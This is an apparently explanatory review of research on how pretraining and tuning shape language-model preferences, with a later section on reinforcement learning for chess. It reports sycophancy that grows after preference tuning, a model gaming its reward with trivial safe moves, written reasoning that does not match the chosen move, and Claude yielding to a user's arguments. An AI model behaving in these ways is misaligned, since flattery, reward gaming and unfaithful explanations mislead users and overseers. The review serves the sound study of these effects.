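To find out whether a model's preferences come from pretraining or tuning, researchers have to ask a base model and its tuned versions the same questions. Such comparisons show that base models already have leanings and that some of these survive tuning, while tuning creates or reverses others, often early in tuning. However, there seems to be no published measurement of how coherent a base model's choices are.

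### Stances during tuning

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked the opinions of four base models through tuning. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and two were from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, at many points during tuning. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. *Value Drifts* cites earlier work by Perez and colleagues, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), which examined whether tuning on raters' preferences moves a model toward its user's beliefs.

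Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the data. When the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. On Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by one point and support for immigration by 15. These shifts matched the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

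Part of the apparent early shift may come from the model learning to answer questions at all. The researchers questioned a base model by adding "Response:" after the question. The model might then continue with more questions or a news story, and GPT-4o had to sort whatever it wrote into one of three stances. But learning to answer can't explain why the same network ended up neutral after one dataset and supportive after another, because both datasets teach a model to answer.

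Next came tuning on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues compared PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, with two methods that need no reward model. One of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the earlier formula for the best possible probabilities, r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. When this replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model, the ln Z terms cancel, because both answers belong to the same prompt:

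P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β ln(p(B)/p₀(B))))

Training then adjusts the language model's own probabilities until this formula fits the raters' choices.

After supervised fine-tuning, training on two standard datasets of such pairs changed the stances little, and the paper concludes that preference tuning rarely changes a model's values. But its figures include exceptions, such as climate change, where support rose by 20 points with PPO and by 27 with the third method, SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had added on immigration.

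The researchers think the small shifts are due to the data. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. The researchers therefore made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only part of the way toward opposition. PPO hardly moved it in either direction, apparently because of the KL penalty, since lowering the penalty's coefficient, β, allowed larger shifts.

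All this concerns what happens after pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues leave the contribution of pretraining itself to future work.

### Questioning a base model fairly

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three base models opinion survey questions with numbered options and recorded which number had the highest score as the next token. The models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, and on all of them in most sets. Liu and colleagues do not interpret these answers as values, because nobody had trained the models to reply with an option number.

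A small example supports their caution. A page asks whether people would rather live in a city (option 1) or a village (option 2), and ends with "Answer:". Suppose that 90% of similar pages continue with "1" for some unrelated reason, such as the start of a numbered list. The other 10% continue with a real answer, and 80% of those people choose the village. The network should then give these probabilities:

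P("1") = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

P("2") = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

When the village is listed first, "1" gets 0.98 and "2" gets 0.02. The network's top answer is the first option in both orders, so an experimenter who records only the top answer finds no preference. But the log odds favour the city by 2.44 when the city is first, and the village by 3.89 when the village is first. Half the difference is 0.72 in favour of the village, or a probability of about 67%. Using both orders and the exact probabilities recovers the direction of the preference, though it understates the 80%.

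Preference tests are better without numbered options. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) rewrites questions about favourite animals as unfinished sentences, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measures the probability of each animal as the next word. It averages over 50 such openings so that the result doesn't depend on any one phrase. It also uses other prompts to test whether the network is more likely to produce the animal's name in every context, which would not be a preference.

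An experimenter can also put a few answered questions above the real one. These set the answer format but also give clues about the speaker. If the sample answers praise fishing and complain about traffic, the network will predict that the same person prefers the village.

Uncertainty about the speaker can make a base model look incoherent even if the format is perfect. Suppose a town must choose between a car park and a bus line. In the training data, 90% of shop owners want the car park, but only 20% of students do. Asked which would do more for the high street, a network might put the chance that a shop owner is answering at 60%. Asked which would make it easier to get around, it might put that chance at 30%. Its probabilities for the car park are then

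High street: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Getting around: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

If the text begins by identifying the speaker, the network answers 90% or 20%, depending on the speaker, under both wordings of the question. Without that information, the favoured option changes with the wording, which looks like instability. An assistant-style question makes the problem worse, because a base model has no settled assistant character to answer as. A fair test would name many different authors, check whether the choices are coherent for each one, and only then look for what the authors have in common.

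Such a test could also reveal a leaning in the network itself. Suppose the network gave the car park 95% for shop owners and 35% for students. Both are about 0.75 higher in log odds than the real figures. The same shift in every character would be hard to attribute to any one of them, though it could still come from unrepresentative training data.

Tuned models need equally careful prompting, since a prompt that suits one version of a model can confuse the other. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of a text to continue. Base models continued it, but tuned models tended to summarise it or answer questions in it until the researchers added an instruction. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses identical prompts for the base and tuned versions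 of Qwen2.5-32B, and describes its comparison as preliminary because it covers only one family of models.

Research on factual knowledge offers a better design. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) found that the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.88 on a test of facts, while the tuned version scored 0.59. The tuned version had received the questions as a chat, so the researchers also tested it with the base model's completion prompt, and they concluded that it had in fact lost some factual knowledge. A study of preferences could likewise test both versions in both formats.

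### Leanings that exist before tuning

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far. It used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked 82 nouns by the probability a model gave each one as the answer, without giving the model options to choose from. The nouns included some about agency (the pursuit of one's own goals), such as "success", and some about communion (relationships with other people), such as "love".

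Gemma 2 2B ranked the communion words higher than Llama 3.2 3B did, and Llama ranked the agency words higher. When the prompt was about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, so Gemma wasn't just more likely to write "love" whatever the prompt. The pretrained versions differed in the same way as the tuned ones, which means tuning can't have created the difference.

This is good evidence of a leaning, but not of coherence. Sorting words by their probability after one prompt always produces a complete ranking without cycles, even if the network's answers to questions about pairs would contradict each other. The prompts also don't specify who is answering, so the two networks may be predicting different people, perhaps because their developers chose different training texts.

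Christian and colleagues also looked at ten reward models that developers had built from Gemma or Llama. These differed in the same way, including two that one developer had trained on the same human comparisons. Among the ten words that each Gemma-based model scored highest, an average of five concerned communion and none concerned agency. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 concerned communion and 2.33 concerned agency.

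The researchers trained their own reward models on identical comparisons to see whether more data would remove the difference. The difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In their experiments, reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, though that team's method is designed to preserve more of the original network.

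Pretraining can therefore influence RLHF twice, through the starting probabilities p₀ and through the reward r. Suppose one base model answers "love" 60% of the time and "freedom" 40%, and another does the reverse. Each developer builds a reward model from its own base model, and each reward model scores the word that base model gives more often 0.5 higher than the other word. With β = 1, RLHF raises the first model's odds of "love" from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^0.5 ≈ 2.5, a probability of 71%, and lowers the second model's probability of "love" to 29%. The gap between the models grows from 20 to 42 percentage points, even if the same raters supplied both developers' comparisons.

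The researchers also turned the RLHF formula around. They treated the tuned Llama as if it were Gemma after further training, and calculated what reward would have produced the change. A plain log ratio of the two probabilities would give extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model ever writes, so they multiplied it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.1, the score is −0.35. If both are below one in a million, the score is almost zero, however large the ratio between them. Of the 85,517 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of tuned Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

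Evidence from inside the networks also points to pretraining, but less clearly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models and found that the activations for five kinds of moral language were already separable in all of them. Tuning altered this structure selectively but did not create it. However, a network has to recognise moral language to predict a sermon or a court ruling, whether or not it has moral preferences. The threshold for separation was also low, at 0.55 on a scale where chance is 0.5.

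### Preferences that appear during tuning

The developers of OLMo, an open family of models, release its intermediate versions, which makes it easier to find out when a preference appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) measured how strongly OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct favours harmless options. In plain text, the bias stayed flat from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, rose sharply at DPO, and then did not change with reinforcement learning.

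A sister model, OLMo 3 32B Think, went through the same stages but stayed near the base model's level throughout. The Instruct model's DPO data consisted of ranked replies in conversations, while the Think model's data paired strong reasoning with weak reasoning. DPO alone was therefore not enough to produce the bias. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation that preference tuning changes a value when the preferred and rejected answers differ on that value.

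*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO. A simple rule produced half of the roughly 250,000 main preference pairs by treating an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs judged by a GPT model. The paper argues that neutral data can transfer the tendency, so a developer who searched the pairs for flattery might not find the cause.

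A tuned model may still use parts it developed in pretraining. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) in a tuned model and its base model. Seven of the ten early heads and nine of the ten late heads that mattered most for sycophancy were the same in both. The strongest late heads had nearly identical effects, but the effect of the strongest early heads was more than twice as large after tuning. In that model, tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

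Choices between brands fit this pattern less well. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) checked 26 product categories and found that DPO did not favour the base model's second choice over the brand that became the pick. One might expect DPO to promote the second choice if it only sharpened what was already likely.

Liu and colleagues controlled the tuning data more closely. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of training answers that matched each group from 0 to 100%. On questions the training covered, the tuned models were more one-sided than the data. For example, if 70% of the training answers matched the Democratic majority, more than 70% of the model's answers did. The effect remained when the researchers used the model's full answer probabilities, so it was not only a result of always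 picking the most probable answer, which would exaggerate even a perfectly learned 70/30 split.

The order of training also mattered. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers removed an existing preference, but a balanced round of DPO barely changed it, and undoing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. A finished chat model's preferences may therefore come from an early stage of tuning and survive the later ones. Comparing only the base model with the final version can't show this.

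### Is the coherence there before tuning?

Nobody seems to have fitted utilities to a base model's choices as Mazeika and colleagues did for chat models, although several recent studies come close.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked how to give a model new beliefs or habits without damaging it. The usual method is to write documents that describe the desired behaviour and train a finished chat model to predict them. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base model on the documents, recorded the change in its weights, and added that change to the chat model. They call this grafting:

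grafted weights = tuned weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights)

To check for damage, they collected choices between 500 items and fitted utilities to them. They then calculated the average of |2P − 1| over pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing the first item. A pair that the model splits evenly counts as 0, a 75% preference as 0.5 and a certain choice as 1. The results, multiplied by 100, were:

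| Model | Original chat model | Documents trained into the chat model | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Nutter and colleagues suspect that further training of the chat model interferes with the tuning that made it coherent. If so, tuning contributes a good deal to coherent preferences. But the table includes only tuned models, so the base models might have scored just as well. The measure also reflects how decisive a model's choices are, and a model can become less decisive without its ranking becoming less consistent.

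A tuned model may not have a single ranking either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) collected choices from seven tuned models and found that several underlying rankings predicted those choices better than one. A predictor that mixes several authors, like the three in the earlier example who rank chess openings differently, would produce this pattern. One character who judges by different standards in different situations could equally produce it.

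An experimenter could test where the coherence comes from by turning Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into unfinished sentences attributed to many named authors, then fitting utilities to a base model's probabilities for each author. If the choices were coherent for each author and cyclic only when no author was named, pretraining would have produced the coherence, and tuning would mainly have determined whose preferences the model expresses. If the choices were inconsistent even for clearly described authors, more of the coherence would have come from tuning.

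### Changing the pretraining text

Researchers can also measure the influence of pretraining by changing what goes into it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse. More documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Tuning weakened these effects but did not remove them.

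This is stronger evidence of cause than comparing Llama with Gemma, because the researchers chose what to vary. It also suggests how stories about AI could influence a chat model, since a network that has learned what AI systems usually do will tend to predict that its own Assistant does the same. But the experiment measured good and bad behaviour, and a model could score well or badly on that without ranking outcomes coherently. The models were also small by current standards, and their developers could repeat descriptions of AI far more often than they occur on the web.

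How much of a model's earlier preferences survives tuning depends on what the tuning is for. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) studied models that had learned compassion for animals in mid-training, a stage of next-token training between pretraining and tuning. Tuning for helpfulness weakened the compassion, while tuning for programming preserved it. The result held for two datasets and two training methods and, for animal compassion, in every language tested. This is like the earlier example in which training for warmth changed a model's chess because the two shared weights. Inside a network, compassion may have more in common with conversation than with programming.

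### Chatbot text in pretraining data

A base model is a clean test of pretraining only if its training text contains no output from tuned models. Since ChatGPT's release, a great deal of chatbot writing has appeared on the web. Milička and colleagues point out that one can't rule out its presence in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. They prefer OpenAI's older davinci-002, which they compare to "pre-nuclear steel", which scientists value because it was made before atomic tests could contaminate it.

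Chatbot-written text in the pretraining data could make a base model look more coherent than human text alone would. A perfect predictor's most likely answers follow any complete ranking that more than half of its authors share, and the chat models that Wang and colleagues tested had similar rankings. If chatbots wrote more than half of the training pages where someone asks a direct question and gets a tidy answer, a base model asked in that format would reproduce the chatbots' ranking, and its coherence would come from other developers' tuning.

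The preferences could also enter through text that isn't about preferences. Liu and colleagues trained small models on the answers of larger ones with known political leanings, using only tasks without opinion questions, and the small models still picked up the leanings. Filtering chatbots' opinions out of the pretraining data might therefore not keep the preferences out.

Older models are an imperfect solution because Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increased with capability. If davinci-002 had inconsistent preferences, that might be because it is weak. One could instead train two new base models of the same size, one on text from before late 2022 and one on recent text, and ask both the same questions. With an existing model, dating the document 2015 or naming an author who died before chatbots existed might help.

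### Selecting a character, creating one, or neither

Marks and colleagues attribute a chat model's preferences to a character that pretraining made available and that tuning then selected and refined. Anthropic adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that it would not know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way. The effects of AI stories in pretraining fit this account well, as do the attention heads that exist before tuning and grow stronger during it.

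If tuning only selects among characters by changing how likely each one is, the tuned model's probability of choosing an option is a weighted average of the characters' probabilities. In the example of the shop owner and the student, the probability of wanting the car park must therefore stay between 20% and 90%. If a tuned model chose the car park 99% of the time, and no character in the base model came close to that, selection couldn't be the whole explanation. The word "refined" makes the theory harder to refute, because refining a character enough amounts to creating a new one. A commenter replying to Marks and colleagues raised the related possibility that reinforcement learning on a much larger scale would distort the character instead of switching to another.

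Another possibility is that tuning creates preferences the base model didn't have. The best evidence for this is the harmlessness bias that appears in one OLMo model at DPO and never appears in its sister model. The stances that followed the fine-tuning data are weaker evidence, because a base model can presumably write both supportive and neutral answers about immigration. This explanation would be less plausible if the base model showed the supposedly new preference when its prompt described a careful, helpful assistant. The OLMo comparison doesn't rule that out, since the bias may be absent in plain text only because nothing in the text called for such a character.

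In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière doubts that tuning gives a model values in any deep sense. He writes that base models "behave erratically" and have no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In his view, tuning makes them helpful, honest and harmless only in the sense that it disposes them to respond in certain ways to certain prompts. As evidence, he points to attacks that set these norms against one another, for example by making a harmful request look like a case where helpfulness matters most. People often resist such manipulation by considering which norm should take priority. Millière argues that language models, even those trained to reason, lack a robust ability to do this.

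His description of base models depends partly on how one questions them. In his example, GPT-3 repeats or varies a factual question instead of answering it, as one might expect from a predictor without enough context to identify the kind of document it is continuing. His main argument doesn't depend on base models being erratic, though. A chat model could show a coherent ranking in a forced-choice test with no adversarial prompting, then stop following it when someone writes a clever prompt.

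Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the same kind of training can produce preferences that are easy or hard to change, depending on the model's training history. They tried several ways of changing the tuned models' political answers, including prompts that push against them. One prompt-based method, OVERRIDE, changed 39% of answers in models that were neutral after the first stage of tuning and Democratic after the second, but only 2% in models that were Republican after both. Part of this gap may be due to the parties, because the method changed just 10% of answers in models that went from neutral to Republican.

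A model could keep giving "Republican" answers under pressure out of habit, so its persistence doesn't show that it reasoned its way to them. It would count against Millière if a model resolved an unfamiliar conflict between its norms the same way under many wordings and attacks, but changed its answer when a morally relevant fact changed.

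## 2025–2026: reinforcement learning aimed at chess, and how current models play

A chess engine can distinguish a strong move from a merely plausible one, which few human raters can do. Developers can therefore replace RLHF's reward model with a verifiable reward, the engine's grade for each move. Several research groups have tried this on ordinary language models since 2025.

### A grade for every move

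In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues trained three base models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They split Lichess puzzles into 19,200 single positions. Each prompt gave the position in FEN, a one-line code for where the pieces stand, and listed every legal move. The model reasoned in writing and then named a move.

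The researchers compared two rewards. One gave 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for anything else. The other gave the estimated probability of winning after the move, so a move that left a 67% chance of winning received 0.67. The estimates came from a separate chess network trained on 15 billion examples graded by Stockfish.

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same prompt several times (eight here) and raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. A model that finds the solution 2% of the time would miss it in all eight answers about 85% of the time (0.98^8), so with the all-or-nothing reward it would learn nothing from most groups. The graded reward still scores a decent move above a blunder. In the experiments, the all-or-nothing reward failed completely for two of the three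 models. The graded reward generally did better, and it also beat supervised fine-tuning on the best moves.

In theory, such a reward changes play enormously. Suppose that in the club game the engine scores the knight retreat at 0.9 and the pawn capture at 0.5. Hwang and colleagues set the KL penalty's coefficient at 0.001, so the formula for the optimal probabilities multiplies the odds of the retreat over the capture by e^(0.4/0.001), or e^400. Pretraining favours playing the capture 70% of the time and the retreat 30%, but the optimal policy under this objective plays the retreat practically every time.

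The trained models fell far short of that, levelling off at 25–30% of 10,000 new puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Chess models rated 1800 solve 66.5% of them. Fine-tuning first on about 1,000 explanations by OpenAI's o3 made the reasoning look more thorough, but the models still levelled off at the same point, and Llama's results got worse.

Hwang and colleagues think the base models had learned too little chess in pretraining for reinforcement learning to build on. When they left the list of legal moves out of the prompt, the models learned nothing useful. They also asked six models, three base and three tuned, to give the position after one to five moves, and every model scored 0%. This test is harder than it looks because the model had to write the new position as a FEN string. Karvonen's small network tracked the board well internally but never had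 to write out the position.

### A tuned model that beat its base

Hwang and colleagues also gave the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, the tuned version of one of their base models. It did consistently better than the base version, which suggests that tuning does not always make a model worse at chess.

Their tests before any chess training suggest why it didn't. The models had to choose the better of two moves:

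| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 52.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the tuned models showed almost no judgment of chess. The base models scored lower, but their judgment can't have been worse than chance. Most likely, Llama often failed to give a usable answer, because if it had really preferred the weaker move 87% of the time, reversing its answers would have produced a fairly good player. Hwang and colleagues say they tested the Instruct versions because these follow the required format better, and they assume that both versions know the same chess.

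The Qwen result therefore shows that tuning does not always lower chess scores, but it is weak evidence about how tuning affects chess skill, because neither version had much skill.

### Starting from better explanations

Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, got more out of reinforcement learning by preparing the model differently. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash Stockfish's best line of play for each puzzle and told it to explain the solution as if working it out itself. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on about 39,000 of these explanations.

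The small model had started near zero. After fine-tuning, it chose the right first move in 40.9% of 900 test puzzles, and reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward raised this to 48.1%. These figures aren't comparable with the 25–30% plateau, which was measured on whole solutions, but they suggest that the plateau came from the starting point and not from a limit of reinforcement learning. If a model solves 40.9% of puzzles and all are equally hard, eight attempts at one puzzle will all fail only 1.5% of the time, so nearly every group of attempts contains a correct answer to reinforce.

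Some kinds of partial credit lowered accuracy. When Tang and colleagues gave half the reward for a move with the correct starting or destination square, accuracy fell to 39.3%, below its level before reinforcement learning. Moving the right piece to the wrong square can lose the game, but this reward still gave credit for resembling the correct move. The graded reward in the earlier study measured how good the move was.

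### Legal moves and good moves

In both studies the prompt listed the legal moves. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) left the list out when they asked for a move, and scored legality and quality separately. They measured quality by where an engine ranked the move among the legal moves, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. They started from Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, whose moves were legal only 8% of the time.

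They compared two main kinds of supervised training, each mixed with smaller amounts of other data. In one, the model saw a position and had to output the best move immediately. In the other, it had to output the next four to six moves of best play by both sides, then the resulting change in centipawns. Reinforcement learning followed, on four tasks: suggesting a move, choosing the best of five, choosing the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. The arrows in this table run from the end of supervised training to the end of reinforcement learning:

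| Model | Legal moves | Average rank of legal moves | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, untrained | 8% | 0.56 | 19% |
| Trained on best moves | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 29% → 60% |
| Trained on lines of play | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 28% → 57% |
| Trained on both in turn | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 31% → 62% |
| gpt-oss-120b, for comparison | 94% | 0.66 | 57% |

In these large runs, the models improved on both counts and overtook gpt-oss-120b, a much bigger open model from OpenAI, at suggesting moves.

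In a smaller run, legality rose while quality fell. The researchers trained that model on the move-suggestion task alone. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 34% to 82%, but their average rank dropped from 0.63 to 0.52. Over half its moves were now trivial ones, such as nudging a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling the king or a rook, up from 4%. If an illegal move scores zero, the average score still doubled:

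before: 0.34 × 0.63 ≈ 0.21

after: 0.82 × 0.52 ≈ 0.43

Part of the drop in rank may come from the change in positions, because a model that can move legally in only a third of them probably does so in the easy ones. The surge in trivial moves is harder to explain this way, and a harmless pawn push is a safe way to avoid a score of zero.

The model from the best large run was still a limited player. In positions with unusual combinations of pieces, it found a checkmate 14.8% of the time, compared with 78.3% for gpt-oss-120b. It also played poorly in full games against o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect it was weak in openings because they had trained it mostly on later positions.

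### Reasoning that doesn't lead to the move

The models in this study wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers had gpt-oss-120b grade that reasoning from 1 to 10 for how effective and efficient it was and whether it matched the final move. During reinforcement learning, the average grade fell from 5.0 to 2.2 for the model trained on best moves and rose from 4.9 to 5.1 for the model trained on lines of play.

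In one example from the first model, the reasoning is about moving the king to f2 and then about activating the rooks. The answer is a move from b2 to b3, which doesn't appear in the reasoning.

The model with the worse reasoning was also the better player, with an average rank of 0.82 against 0.75. The reward depended on the move, not on whether the reasoning supported it. Supervised training had already taught this model to go straight from a position to a move, so it could earn the reward with reasoning that contributed little to the choice. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that such a model may be trying to justify a move it has in effect already chosen.

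The AI judge's scores for whether the reasoning matched the move are imperfect, and had correlations of 0.68 and 0.43 with those of two of the researchers. A separate check found that the reasoning became more accurate about the board after reinforcement learning, even though it became less connected to the answer. The share of moves it mentioned that were legal rose from 48% to 83%.

This also limits what we can learn by asking a model about its preferences. If its written reasons can fail to match its move in chess, where an engine can check both, then a fluent explanation of why it prefers one charity to another is poor evidence of what produced the choice.

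### A puzzle solver that can do nothing else

High puzzle scores can come from a very narrow skill. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026), who was not on the team that used Gemini's explanations, trained a 25-million-parameter network called KinGPT from scratch, using only chess positions paired with best moves. The strongest version learned from 13.4 million positions, nearly all from Lichess puzzles. On 600 new positions with a forced checkmate in one to three moves, it found a correct move 84.6% of the time, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT-Base, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

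Another version of KinGPT trained only on games that Stockfish played against weaker copies of itself. It scored 2.2%, and only 28.3% of its moves were legal. Tang takes the contrast as evidence that these models depend heavily on the kind of positions they train on. But this version trained on about 55,000 positions, some 240 times fewer than the puzzle-only version, so the amount of data could explain much of the failure.

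The study also repeated part of the ChessGPT comparison between a base model and its chat version. In the original tests, announcing that a checkmate was available more than doubled the base model's score. Here, a similar announcement raised the score only from 27.9% to 30.5%, which could be chance. The new test included longer checkmates and used a different prompt, so it doesn't disprove the first result, but it does show that the announcement brings out the model's skill only under some conditions.

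With one attempt per position, the chat version scored 21.3% and the base model 27.9%, with overlapping margins of error. With ten attempts, counting a success if any of them was right, the chat version scored 38.0% and the base model 58.7%, a gap well outside the margins of error. Chat tuning, which here meant only supervised fine-tuning, seems to have made good moves harder to find, even with repeated sampling.

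Tang argues that checking a general model's moves takes fewer resources than training it on chess. RedPajama 3B, the model from which ChessGPT was made, found a correct move 1.2% of the time. With up to ten attempts, and a program that checked whether each move was legal and good and listed the alternatives, it found a correct move 21.2% of the time. It also produced a legal move in 95.3% of positions, up from 19.3%. The gain in legal moves is useful, but the gain in correct moves is weak evidence of chess skill, because picking legal moves at random ten times succeeds about 25% of the time in a position with 35 legal moves and one correct answer.

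### How well general models play

Most users play against general models that nobody has specially trained on chess puzzles. Tang and colleagues tested many of these on their 900 puzzles, with reasoning switched on wherever a model offered it:

| Model | Correct first move | Average length of answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 76.7% | 12,193 tokens |
| gemini-3-pro | 75.4% | 3,182 tokens |
| Their own 4-billion-parameter model | 48.1% | 178 tokens |
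| gemini-3-flash | 40.8% | 6,418 tokens |
| gpt-5-chat | 38.3% | 925 tokens |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 25.6% | 3,227 tokens |
| deepseek-chat-v3.1 | 20.0% | 11,249 tokens |

OpenAI's gpt-5 solved twice as many puzzles as gpt-5-chat, its version for conversation. This could be another case of chat tuning weakening play, but gpt-5 also wrote 13 times as much before answering, so its reasoning could explain the gap. Separating the two effects would require limiting both models to answers of the same length. Length doesn't fully explain the results either, since DeepSeek's model wrote nearly as much as gpt-5 and solved far fewer puzzles.

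The prompt listed the legal moves, so most of these failures are probably weak moves rather than illegal ones. The lowest scores are an exception. Google's gemma-3-27b solved none of the 900 puzzles, while picking from the list at random would have solved a few dozen, so the model must have had trouble with the notation or the answer format.

All these general models date from 2025. Rating a model requires whole games. Public leaderboards such as LLM Chess collect them by having models play against an opponent that moves at random and an engine of known strength. o3 came first in the 2025 chess exhibition held by Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that even the leading reasoning models in that exhibition often made illegal moves or simple blunders.

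*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post, gives 2026 figures from ChessBench, another public benchmark. It reports that the best model, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, was rated 1149 and lost up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves. Some weaker models lost about a third of theirs that way. These figures need checking against the benchmark itself, because Claude wrote the post's summary after the blogger had argued it out of its initial objections, and chat models are known to come round to a user's view.

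Judging by the summary's own figures, weak legal moves must account for most of the gap between this model and a good club player. If games last 40 moves, losing 8.5% of them to illegal moves implies an error rate of about 0.2% per move. That is similar to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rate, and it lowers a rating by only about 30 Elo points. This counts against the summary's claim that the low ratings come from a failure to keep track of the board, though losing track of a piece can also lead to weak legal moves.

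The post also reports that Claude Opus made legal moves 73% of the time when given a list of them, up from 8% without the list. This fits the idea that the model has trouble working out which moves are legal. But it could have copied any move from the list, so a poor grasp of the board can't explain the 27% of moves that were still illegal. Those failures look more like trouble with the format, as in the earlier experiments with prompts.

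### Turning a strong player into an ordinary one

Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, instead adapted a strong chess network to imitate ordinary players. They froze the weights of a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself, and trained additional parts around it. These parts use a written description of the game, with details such as the players' ratings and the opening, to adjust the network's calculations.

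On 25,000 Lichess positions with such descriptions, the original network's first choice matched the person's move 39.2% of the time. The additions raised this to 55.9%, ahead of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 53.1%. The probabilities of different moves changed fairly smoothly with the rating in the prompt. At ratings far below those in the training data, the play became stronger again, probably because the frozen network had more influence on the moves.

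Siu and Istead then trained the model further to predict other things people do, such as how long they think and when they resign. This had mixed effects on how well it followed prompts. Its first choice matched the person's move slightly less often (54.8%), but the average probability it gave to that move rose from 43.0% to 43.3%. The clearest loss was on prompts that spelled out the moves of an opening, where accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.0%.

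### Does a model trained on chess want to win?

In the three language-model studies that used reinforcement learning, the models answered questions about single positions, and none received a reward for winning a game. The training covers only chess prompts, and it makes good moves more likely when a prompt asks for them. A model that an engine has graded on thousands of moves therefore gains a skill and a disposition to use it on chess prompts, but not necessarily a desire to win.

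The four tasks used by Dionisopoulos and colleagues illustrate how closely a model's disposition follows the prompt. Reinforcement learning raised their best model's accuracy at choosing the best of five moves from 31% to 62%, and at choosing the *worst* of five from 31% to 64%. Both tasks require knowing which moves are good, and the prompt determines which choice earns the reward. Likewise, the model that learned to shuffle its rooks had acquired a disposition that scored well under its particular reward function but was useless for winning.

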